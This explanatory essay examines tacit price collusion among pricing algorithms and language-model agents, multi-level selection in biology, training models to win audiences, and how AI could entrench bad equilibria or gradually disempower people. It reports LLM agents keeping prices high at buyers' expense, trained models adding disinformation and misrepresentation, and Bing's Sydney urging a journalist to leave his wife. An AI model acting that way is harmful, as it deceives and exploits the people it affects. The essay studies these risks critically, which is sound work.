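*Who Leads and Who Collects*, by Lee (2026), tested four cheap models from different companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 per cent, and a DeepSeek model 24 per cent. GPT-5 nano captured none, but buyers did not benefit, because its prices usually drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. Gemini always opened at a price of 3.00, and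 markets with two Gemini sellers and two Claude or DeepSeek sellers were more profitable than the average of the two models' separate markets. In mixed markets, Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others priced a few cents below it.

These findings are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues. Impatience changes how much a seller gains from undercutting, and missing data changes whether it can detect undercutting by rivals, but switching to a different brand of model may change neither. A regulator who wanted lower prices would probably achieve more by limiting sellers' access to rivals' prices than by making them buy from different AI companies.

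### Are these outcomes equilibria?

High prices in an experiment may be an equilibrium, or they may persist only because the programs are still learning or because no seller has tried a different price. Calvano and colleagues found evidence of an equilibrium: their programs retaliated when one was forced to cut its price. Critics replied that the programs may simply have stopped experimenting too early. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that no program can learn to collude while its rival sets prices at random, because a rival that ignores past behaviour cannot punish it.

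Bichler and colleagues let learning run much longer. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. Markets in which neither program could calculate what other prices would have earned typically took about 600,000 rounds to get there. That is nearly 70 years at one price an hour, or a week at one price a second. Slow learning can therefore cost buyers as much as a true equilibrium would. The result does not overturn the 2020 finding, because the seven algorithms did not include Q-learning and one of them stayed near the highest allowed price when it played against itself.

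Whether language models in the same market kept prices high depended on how the researchers set them up. Some agents saw every past price, including the rival's, and chose a new price each round. Against copies of themselves, they kept prices so high that buyers received only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. Others saw only a summary of their own results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 or 50 rounds. Their prices fell close to cost, and buyers received 95 per cent of the gains. Further tests used the market from the 2020 study. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history each cut the excess over the competitive price by roughly half, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference.

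Some of these markets never settled. In one run with three agents, prices repeatedly fell towards cost and jumped back up. In a run with four, all the agents held the highest allowed price from round 74. In another run, one agent stayed at the maximum while its rival matched it in two thirds of the last 100 rounds, priced one step lower in the rest, and took 66 per cent of the profit. Each is a single run, so the differences may be due to chance. Bichler and colleagues decline to call such patterns equilibria because they did not test whether an agent could have gained by behaving differently.

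There is evidence that one could. One algorithm, which could calculate what every price would have earned, stayed a step or two below the high-priced agent and took 71 per cent of the profit over the 300 rounds. The agent gave up its high price only after about 200 rounds. After round 30 in Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude cut their prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. At 3.00, every seller earned less than half the competitive profit. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that alone cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned roughly 16 times as much that round. The agents described the freeze at 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

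Fish and colleagues found only mild retaliation. With the instructions that led to the highest prices, an agent lowered its price by about 1 cent after a 10-cent cut by its rival, and by about 2 cents in the long run if the rival kept its lower price. In that market, even a perfectly patient seller who expected no stronger response would set a price near 1.56, only a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. These estimates average over small price changes, so they could miss a sharp reaction to a large cut. Still, the high prices between language models look more like untested habits than equilibria, because the agents avoid price cuts to prevent a price war that their rivals might never start.

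Such a habit is stable only while no seller tests it. Sellers who all use similarly cautious models may not test it for a long time, but one competitor with a program that experiments could end it.

### Petrol stations, flats and batteries

The best-known field study covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They used adoption across each station's brand to account for possible differences between adopters and other stations that also affect margins. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

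This pattern is hard to explain if the software only forecasts demand better, because a station with no competitor would benefit from that too. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, the increase was almost a third and took a couple of years to appear, about as long as people have taken to reach collusion in a similar market. The delay suggests that the programs were learning, but it does not show whether they had learned to retaliate or had only stopped undercutting.

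Newer studies suggest that prices can stay high without any threat of retaliation when one program sets them for several competitors. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites work by Calder-Wang and Kim on rental housing, which found that a pricing algorithm shared by competing landlords takes their rivals' profits into account. The 2026 study examines electricity markets where competing batteries get their bids from the same outside companies. It argues that sharing a supplier leads competitors to behave similarly because their bids draw on the same information, but it found no sign of this in the markets for keeping the grid's frequency steady.

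## What happens when selection acts at several levels at once

Sellers who all keep prices high earn more than sellers in a price war, but within a single market the one who undercuts the others often earns the most. So whether cooperation pays depends on whether we compare whole markets or the sellers within one. The same problem arises in biology with genes, cells and animals, where selection can act at once on individuals and on the groups they form, sometimes in opposite directions. Biologists call this multi-level selection.

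### Losing in every group, gaining overall

Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, with 80 cooperators in group A and 20 in group B. If *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, each cooperator leaves 0.6 + 2*p* offspring and each non-cooperator leaves 1 + 2*p*. Every animal leaves more offspring when its group has more cooperators, but cooperators leave 0.4 fewer than non-cooperators in the same group.

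| | Cooperators' offspring | Others' offspring | Share of cooperators before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 80 × 2.2 = 176 | 20 × 2.6 = 52 | 80% | 77% |
| **Group B** | 20 × 1.0 = 20 | 80 × 1.4 = 112 | 20% | 15% |
| **Both** | 196 | 164 | 50% | 54% |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups and still gain overall, because most of them live in the group that grows faster. In the early 1970s George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself genetics, found an equation that separates the two effects. For groups of equal size it is

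*W̄* Δ*P* = Cov(*Wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E(*Wᵢ* Δ*pᵢ*)

where *P* is the overall share of cooperators, *pᵢ* their share in group *i*, *Wᵢ* that group's average number of offspring, and *W̄* the average of *Wᵢ* over all groups. The covariance (Cov) is the between-group part, and it is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The last term averages the changes inside the groups, giving more weight to groups that leave more offspring.

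Here the groups average 2.28 and 1.32 offspring, so *W̄* is 1.8. Group A's average is 0.48 above *W̄*, and its share of cooperators is 0.3 above the average share. Group B is equally far below on both, so the covariance is 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.144. The within-group term is −0.064. Dividing each term by 1.8 gives a gain of 8 percentage points between groups and a loss of 3.6 within them, for a net gain of 4.4 points.

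If the groups never mix again, the gain does not last. Group A goes on outgrowing group B for a while, and the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 61 per cent in the fourth generation. By then nearly all the animals belong to group A, so selection between groups has little further effect, while the share of cooperators within group A keeps falling. Their overall share is below 50 per cent by the eighth generation and about 1 per cent by the twentieth.

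Cooperators would also decline if the 360 offspring formed new groups of 100 at random. Every group would then contain roughly the same share of cooperators, and that share would drop to about 49 per cent in the next generation. Cooperators keep gaining only if something makes the new groups differ as much as the old ones did, for example if relatives stay together.

### Choosing hens by the cage

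Poultry breeders can choose which level to select on. Suppose a hen's genes add 10 eggs a year to her own output, but her pecking reduces the output of each of her eight cage mates by 2. She lowers the cage's total output by 6, yet a breeder who picks the best layers will pick her. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule that, in a group of *n*, an animal's value to a breeder is its genes' effect on itself plus *n* − 1 times their effect on each companion.

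*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens living one to a cage. Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen. Ellen and colleagues note that deaths from cannibalism are very sensitive to crowding, light and climate, so some of the drop in mortality may reflect differences between years. Muir compared the selected hens only with unselected ones, so the experiment does not show what choosing the best individual birds would have done.

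Ellen and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Muir compared two ways of breeding Japanese quail for weight at about six weeks. The birds were kept in groups of 16. When Muir chose parents by their genes' estimated effect on the weight of the whole group, average weight rose over six generations. When Muir chose them by the estimated effect on their own weight, average weight fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, and more birds died.

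*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues from the hens that institutions should evaluate groups of scientists instead of individuals, because the most productive hens are also the nastiest. That claim about hens is too general. In crossbred hens, genes that help a bird survive tend to shorten its cage mates' lives, and Ellen and colleagues predict that selecting individual survivors from cages of unrelated birds would cut average survival by 8 days in one generation. In purebred hens, the same method should add nearly 10 days. Before applying the lesson, a university would have to find out whether its most successful scientists help or harm their colleagues.

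### Trees, mice and tumours

Forest trees grow taller than is best for them collectively, because there is no selection among whole forests to keep them short. Suppose a tree's share of the sunlight brings in 10 units of sugar a year, and every 5 metres of trunk uses 1 of them. Each tree would have 9 units left in a stand of 5-metre trees, but only 4 in a stand of 30-metre trees. But if a tree 5 metres taller than its neighbours captures 3 extra units and uses only 1 more, the stand cannot stay short. The trees grow until extra height would use more sugar than it brings in, and together they catch no more light than before.

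Breeding trials have measured this kind of competition in trunk diameter, though not in height. Ellen and colleagues collected figures for the blue gum, a eucalyptus, in which inherited differences account for 34 to 42 per cent of the variation in diameter when only each tree's own growth is counted. When the effect on neighbours is included, the heritable variation available to a breeder falls to 5 to 8 per cent. Most of a tree's inherited gain in thickness is offset by its neighbours' lost growth, so planting the offspring of the thickest trees would add little wood.

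Genes can also spread at the expense of the animal that carries them. A male mouse with one copy of a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype passes it to about 90 per cent of his offspring instead of half, and in many versions an embryo with two copies dies. A lethal version with no other effects would spread until two thirds of adults carried it and a fifth of all embryos died. Wild mice carry it less often than that. In 1960 Richard Lewontin and Leslie Dunn suggested that small colonies die out when it becomes too common in them, which would be selection between groups. Later researchers found that carriers' sperm compete badly when a female mates with several males, which could also explain why it is less common than expected.

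In cancer, the group is the body and the individuals are its cells. A cell line that divides faster than its neighbours takes over locally, although it usually dies with the patient. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models tumour cells that use sugar quickly but wastefully and release lactic acid. With the chosen parameters, once these cells make up about 10 per cent of the population, the acid kills cells faster than they can grow, so the cells that compete best within the tumour end up destroying it. This result was calculated from the model, not observed in patients.

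### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists call such an outcome evolutionary suicide. *Evolutionary suicide (2005)*, a review of the theory, defines it as a process in which a viable population adapts in a way that leaves it unable to persist.

In a simple model of how this can happen, a population has density *N*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and grows at a rate of *N*(1 − *N*) per head before deaths from fighting. Growth is slow at low density because mates are hard to find, and at high density because food runs short. If fighting kills animals at a rate of *m* per head, the population is steady where *N*(1 − *N*) = *m*. An animal slightly more aggressive than its rivals wins more mates, so aggression spreads and *m* gradually rises.

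At *m* = 0.16 the population is stable at a density of 0.8 and recovers from any disaster that leaves it above 0.2. At 0.24 it is stable at 0.6 and recovers only if it stays above 0.4. Above 0.25 it dies out from any starting density, even though its stable density just below that threshold is still about 0.5. This suddenness matters because in a gradual decline there would be fewer and fewer rivals to fight, and aggression would normally stop being advantageous before the population died out.

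In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) found a similar loss of safety margin in yeast. Yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks down table sugar, but 99 per cent of the product drifts away to other cells. The researchers mixed normal yeast with a strain that lacked the gene for the enzyme, then diluted the cultures 667-fold each day and let them regrow. Normal cells fell to about 9 per cent of the population, yet the population was only about 3 per cent smaller than one of normal cells alone.

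When the researchers diluted the cultures 32,000-fold for one day, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed ones died out. In populations below the density needed for survival, selection was favouring cooperation again, but too late to prevent collapse. The share of producers was rising as the cultures collapsed, because producers keep a little of the sugar they make and so do better when cells are scarce. When the team instead raised the daily dilution permanently to 1,739-fold, one of six mixed cultures survived when the change was sudden, and all six survived when it was made in two steps.

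*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* objects to calling this yeast a tragedy of the commons. Because producers keep 1 per cent of the sugar, they have an advantage when they are rare, and the two strains coexist. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the finding that mixed cultures were easier to kill.

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* comes closer to true suicide. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into hardy spores and many of the others die. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes cheater strains that form few spores on their own but more than their share in mixed groups. Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put such mixtures through several cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters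 persisted, while others spread until they caused their own extinction, sometimes along with that of the whole population.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many kinds of ecological model but that few researchers have looked for it empirically. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists possible cases in nature, including large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. Selection on individuals can favour each of these traits while making the species more likely to die out. But a higher risk of extinction doesn't establish evolutionary suicide, because the final cause may be a changing climate or a new predator, and fossils rarely show which it was.

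### How larger units came to hold together

Despite these conflicts, evolution has repeatedly combined smaller units into larger ones. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these steps the major transitions. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. After each step, parts that had once reproduced on their own could reproduce only as part of the whole.

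In animals, the most important safeguard is that a body usually grows from a single fertilised egg. All its cells start out genetically identical, so the within-group term in Price's equation is close to zero, and a gene can spread only by making whole bodies more successful. The breeding theory likewise predicts that choosing the best individual birds in a cage of clones can never backfire.

Mutations create new differences as cells divide, so large animals need further protection. Early in life, many set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, so a mutant skin cell cannot pass its advantage to the next generation. Damaged cells destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that do not. Sperm and egg production normally gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, a rule that the *t* haplotype breaks. In honeybee colonies, workers eat most of the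 eggs that other workers lay.

These mechanisms remove most of the opportunities to gain at the expense of the whole. They are weakest where selection on whole bodies is weak, so cancer is most common late in life, after most people have had their children.

### Group selection or kin selection?

The gain in the two-group example also follows from kin selection theory, without reference to group success. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is how much it reduces the helper's reproduction, *b* is how much it increases the reproduction of others, and *r* is their relatedness. In this theory *r* measures how much more likely helpers are than non-helpers to be grouped with other helpers, whether or not they are family.

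In the example, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68 per cent cooperators and the average non-cooperator in one with 32 per cent, so *r*, the difference between the two, is 0.36. Each cooperator's help adds 2 offspring in total and reduces its own offspring by 0.4. Since 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 is more than 0.4, cooperation spreads, and the full calculation gives the same rise of 4.4 percentage points.

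Many biologists conclude that group selection is kin selection under another name. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson rejected this in 2010, arguing that kin selection theory needs restrictive assumptions and adds little. More than 130 biologists signed a reply defending the theory.

Price's equation does not settle the part of the disagreement that is about causes. Suppose fast runners leave two offspring and slow ones leave one, whatever group they live in. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of equal size are fast, the equation attributes 6 of the 17 percentage points that fast runners gain to differences between groups, although the group has no effect on how many offspring anyone leaves. Critics take this as a reason not to treat the between-group term as a separate cause.

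A separate, older idea is that whole groups survive or die out according to how well their members cooperate. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* explains that group selection works best if groups are small, exchange few migrants, consist of close relatives and leave no survivors when they fail. Most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much cooperation. In the quail experiment, weight rose ten times as fast in groups of relatives as in groups of strangers. Michael Wade's flour beetles responded to group selection even in randomly formed groups, but an experimenter chose which groups would reproduce.

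The choice of theory matters little for predicting whether a population will get stuck, because both theories imply that cooperation requires cooperators to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

### Agents made of agents

Companies and states also consist of parts, but here both the whole and its members can have goals. Jan Kulveit, who co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague, calls this hierarchical agency. In its announcement, the group points out that game theory describes relations between agents at the same level, such as two firms, but no comparably good theory describes relations between a composite agent and its parts. The group calls this missing theory a "vertical game theory".

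Kulveit told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that social choice theory describes how members' votes produce a collective decision but has no easy way to express a company's wish for more loyal employees. Market models let the whole and its parts influence each other, but only through bids and prices. Kulveit wants a theory that treats the whole and its parts as the same kind of mathematical object, so that it can be applied again at the next level up. Price's equation can be applied level by level in this way, but it counts offspring and does not represent what anyone wants.

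Such a theory could help distinguish a cult from a well-functioning family, a difference Kulveit would like to state formally. A cult's members may sincerely approve of everything they do because the cult has changed their preferences, so a test based only on whether they would prefer another state would not detect a problem. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, belonging makes the members more capable of pursuing their own aims.

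Kulveit sees the same gap in AI systems that must serve several people at once. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a journalist to leave his wife. Kulveit points out that Microsoft had asked for an engaging chatbot and the journalist probably wanted a good story, so the behaviour matched some of what they wanted, but not what Microsoft's public relations department wanted. Without a theory of how to combine conflicting wishes, it is hard to say what the chatbot should have done.

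One reader of the announcement objected that the relation between developers and a single powerful AI is far harder and more dangerous than any of the others, and so deserves the attention. The group answers that these problems interact, so solving one in isolation may not work. That is plausible, but Kulveit has so far only described what the theory should do, which leaves little to test.

### Training models to win an audience

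Training can act as selection when developers keep the outputs that win and discard the rest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) tested how this affects a model's honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon listings, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

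For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who said which they preferred and why. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. They report that the instructions told the models to stay truthful and keep to the source material.

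The trained models won between 50.1 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. In the table, the first figure after training is for imitation and the second is for text feedback.

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresentation in sales pitches** | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
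| **Disinformation in campaign messages** | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| **Populist rhetoric in campaign messages** | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| **Disinformation in social media posts** | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |
| **Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts** | 1.6% | 1.7%, 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2%, 1.4% |

Flagged content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the listing did not mention the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

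The study's best-known figures exaggerate the result. Its abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. With the method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent, well within the variation between repeated checks of the same messages. The 14 per cent rise is an increase from about 23 to 27 flagged pitches in 1,024. The strongest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49.

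Success and dishonesty did not always go together, either. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no extra customers, and Llama's posts became more accurate and won more readers. It is also debatable whether populist rhetoric should count as a harm, since a candidate may sincerely hold populist views.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of a short biography. The models again became more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Disinformation in campaign messages did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Disinformation on social media rose by 9 per cent, compared with 71 per cent in the first experiment. The effect therefore depends on the audience as well as on the pressure to win.

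Real people preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only judged which product they would rather buy. They didn't receive the products, so they couldn't find out whether a claim was false, such as the claim that a watch case was silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers can check claims and punish false ones, which the simulated audience could not do.

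The experiment also doesn't show the race to the bottom that its title suggests, because El and Zou trained each version only once and didn't observe rival sellers responding to one another over time. They did test the two trained versions of each model against each other, and the two split the sales contests almost evenly. If two rivals both trained, each would presumably return to about half the sales, but the extra misrepresentation would remain. That would match the pattern in Alexander's essay. A longer experiment could test this by letting several sellers retrain in turn while customers learn from bad purchases.

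Some model providers already restrict this kind of training. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the election task, but they found no comparable barrier for the sales or social media tasks.

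## How advanced AI could deepen poor equilibria

When sellers train their models to win customers, each model changes the market that rival models were trained for. Trivedi and colleagues think interactions like this could tip a whole society into a worse equilibrium. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which economies, governments and cultures no longer depend on people and so stop serving them. Neither argument requires an AI system that disobeys its owner.

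### Training for a world that does not react

Trivedi and colleagues call an AI system "solipsistic" if its developers trained it as though nothing in the world would respond to it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train models on fixed collections of data and test them on fixed benchmarks.
2. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response, so it no longer faces the conditions it trained for.
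3. A society usually has several possible equilibria, and these reactions can move it from a better one to a worse one.
4. The worse equilibrium may persist even after the developer corrects the system.
5. A developer cannot avoid this by predicting everyone's reactions in advance.

They conclude that even an extremely capable system built this way is unlikely to be cooperative. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones.

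Their "train-test-deploy gap" is a system's performance on historical data minus its performance in use. They call a system self-undermining if the changes that improve its historical score make it do worse in use. One of their examples is a restaurant-booking assistant that reserves more tables than its user needs. Suppose that on last year's data each extra booking raises the user's chance of getting a table by 10 percentage points. Once the assistant is in use, restaurants respond by overbooking, and *b* extra bookings raise the chance by only *b*(10 − 2*b*) points.

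| Extra bookings | Gain on last year's data | Gain in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| **2** | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| **3** | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| **4** | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| **5** | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A developer who checked the results after release would stop at two or three extra bookings. But suppose ten competing assistants share the market equally, and restaurants respond to the average number of extra bookings. Each assistant then bears only a tenth of the reaction it provokes. In equilibrium, each makes about 4.5 extra bookings and gains about 4 points, when each would gain 12.5 if they all made 2.5. They lose about two-thirds of the possible gain, the same proportion as ten herdsmen sharing the pasture.

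Trivedi and colleagues prove that a system undermines itself if other agents' reactions harm it and are strong enough. This is nearly true by definition, so its importance depends on how often reactions are both harmful and strong. Their evidence mainly shows that people and institutions do react. For example, habitual users of satellite navigation form poorer mental maps, and predictive text makes people's writing less varied. But some reactions are beneficial. In a car insurance study that Trivedi and colleagues cite, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers became about 30 per cent safer while an insurer monitored them.

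### Why a later fix may fail

If deploying a system moves a society from one equilibrium's basin of attraction into another's, the "equilibrium selection risk", as Trivedi and colleagues define it, is the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one. The risk is negative if the new equilibrium is better.

Suppose 100 people play the first stag hunt, where hunting stag together pays 3 and hunting hare pays 2, and all of them hunt stag. Forty of them then leave the hunting to AI agents that always choose hare, because the developer trained them never to risk catching nothing. The share hunting stag drops to 60 per cent, below the two thirds needed to make stag worthwhile, so the other 60 people switch to hare too. Everyone now earns 2 instead of 3, a total loss of 100.

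If the developer then updates all 40 agents to hunt stag, a stag hunter earns only 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average, so nobody else joins the agents. If only 30 people had bought the agents, the rest would have kept hunting stag, and the same update would have restored the original state. Applying the definition to a real society would require knowing where such thresholds lie. Trivedi and colleagues do not estimate how often a new system would cross one.

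They give three reasons to doubt that a developer could predict the reactions before release: large-scale deployment creates situations without precedent, people react to predictions about themselves, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to model.

People's reactions to a public forecast don't have to make it wrong. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote without a forecast, but loses a quarter of a point for each point the forecast is above 50. A forecast of 60 would be wrong, because the candidate would get 57.5, but a forecast of 58 would be right. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast can allow for its own effects like this, as long as people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. The forecaster still has to know how strongly people react, which is hard to learn for a system unlike any before it.

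Trivedi and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if prediction improved. In an open society, people expect to be able to contest decisions that affect them, and they may resist or withdraw from an arrangement that a machine imposes, even if it is well calculated.

### Would one system, or more competition, be safer?

Trivedi and colleagues consider an objection, which they trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a single well-aligned system would be safer than many systems that can race, collude or deadlock. They reply that it would still have to operate among people, institutions and other software, and that no rival or backup would limit the damage if its goals were slightly wrong. The booking example partly supports the objection, because a single assistant that served everybody would bear the whole reaction to its extra bookings and would stop at 2.5. Replacing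 many systems with one can therefore remove the harm they do to each other, but it makes any error in the remaining system more dangerous.

Others expect competition to produce cooperation, because users and regulators will reject systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues agree that this can happen when partners meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish cheating before it does much damage. They argue that AI systems often don't meet these conditions, because a company can retrain a system or hide its responsibility for it. But even when the conditions are met, cooperation may not benefit the right people. The pricing agents they cite as a warning met the same rivals in every round, could see those rivals' prices, and avoided undercutting one another at the buyers' expense.

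The remaining objection is that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. Trivedi and colleagues answer that it has already done harm, citing examples such as the Flash Crash of May 2010 and political polarisation on social media. They add that by the time a disaster is undeniable, the technology may be too entrenched to change easily.

Neither example clearly shows a society stuck in a worse equilibrium. In the Flash Crash, American share prices plunged but regained most of the loss within the hour, which is instability rather than lock-in. On polarisation, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months did not measurably change their political attitudes. The experiment could have missed a collective effect, though, because most people around those users kept their old feeds.

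### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. They argue that this could end without any AI system seizing power:

1. These systems serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot function without human work and cooperation.
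2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all their roles.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in those roles will lose out to rivals that do not.
4. As the systems come to need people less, people lose their influence over them, and the systems drift away from what people want.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.

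Their conclusion is that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and might not survive.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Culture has had a similar safeguard in selection between groups. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community, but a belief that AI systems spread could outlast the people it harmed.

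Governments could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They compare such a state to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and so have less need to listen to their citizens.

The evidence from oil states is disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data from as far back as 1800, found in 2011 that growing resource income did not generally make countries more autocratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But even the richest oil state has needed human police and soldiers, so these cases don't show what happens when a government can do without them.

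### Is it only misalignment or a concentration of power?

Critics argue that the scenario reduces to one of two more familiar dangers. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners stay in charge and power becomes concentrated among fewer people. If the owners also lose control, the AI systems must be acting against their wishes, which is misalignment. To illustrate the first case, suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while wages fall from 60 to nothing. The income of capital owners then rises from 40 to 1,000. As long as those owners are all human, humanity as a whole is richer, even if most people have nothing.

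Kulveit and colleagues reply that the larger system can drift even if every AI system follows its instructions. Owners who check every decision will fall behind those who do not, and the work will eventually become too fast and complex for anyone to check. Politicians may keep their formal powers but rely on AI to draft and explain laws. Some AI systems may, in effect, own themselves.

Self-owning AI would not necessarily take over the economy quickly. Suppose such systems hold 1 per cent of all capital and reinvest everything, so their holdings grow by 10 per cent a year, while people's capital grows by 7 per cent because they spend part of their income. The AI systems would own half of all capital after about 166 years. A 30 per cent tax on their returns would keep their share at 1 per cent. That protection requires a government that still acts for people, so the argument relies heavily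 on the claim that societal systems weaken one another.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, has described how people might lose that protection. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he imagined people who live on state payments and must campaign constantly for their share. The same resources could support perhaps millions of simulated beings with more appealing moral claims, so keeping humans alive might come to look irresponsible. Owning property may not be a secure alternative. The Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* discusses how property rights could also erode.

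If AI is well aligned and every system obeys its owner, these arguments are more convincing about how power could become concentrated in a few owners than about how those owners would lose it too. A few dozen people leading the main governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where competition was taking them and agree to stop. Understanding a prisoner's dilemma is not enough to escape it, but a small group whose members deal with one another repeatedly has the best chance.

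Critics also say that a gradual process leaves time to respond. That is true only if people still have enough influence when they recognise the problem.

In the 2025 interview, Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, where "doom" means the destruction of much of what humanity values. The estimate is one person's judgment, and the definition covers more than gradual disempowerment.

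### Four things AI changes

**Speed.** Faster adaptation brings both good and bad changes sooner. In the group of ten hunters who occasionally make mistakes, all-stag lasts about three months on average at one round a day, and all-hare lasts about 1.6 million years. At one round a second, all-stag lasts 87 seconds and all-hare lasts 19 years. The group spends nearly all its time at all-hare at either speed, but at the higher speed all-stag ends before anyone outside the group can react. Trivedi and colleagues expect a similar mismatch between AI systems, which developers can update in days, and laws and habits, which take months or years to change.

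**Scale.** A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The damage to a commons grows when cheap agents allow more independent users to join. More agents do not automatically make it worse, because a million agents working for one company act as a single user if the company limits their total demand.

**Near-identical copies.** A widely used AI model can make the good equilibrium (all-stag) fragile while leaving the bad one (all-hare) almost as stable as before. In the version where stag pays 4 and hare 3, all-stag ends only if about 25 of 100 hunters make a mistake at once, which almost never happens if their mistakes are independent. But if 30 of the hunters use the same model, and it makes the same mistake for all of them in 5 per cent of rounds, each of those mistakes is enough to end all-stag. The same 30 cannot end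 all-hare on their own, because that takes 75.

Buying from different suppliers may not solve this. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

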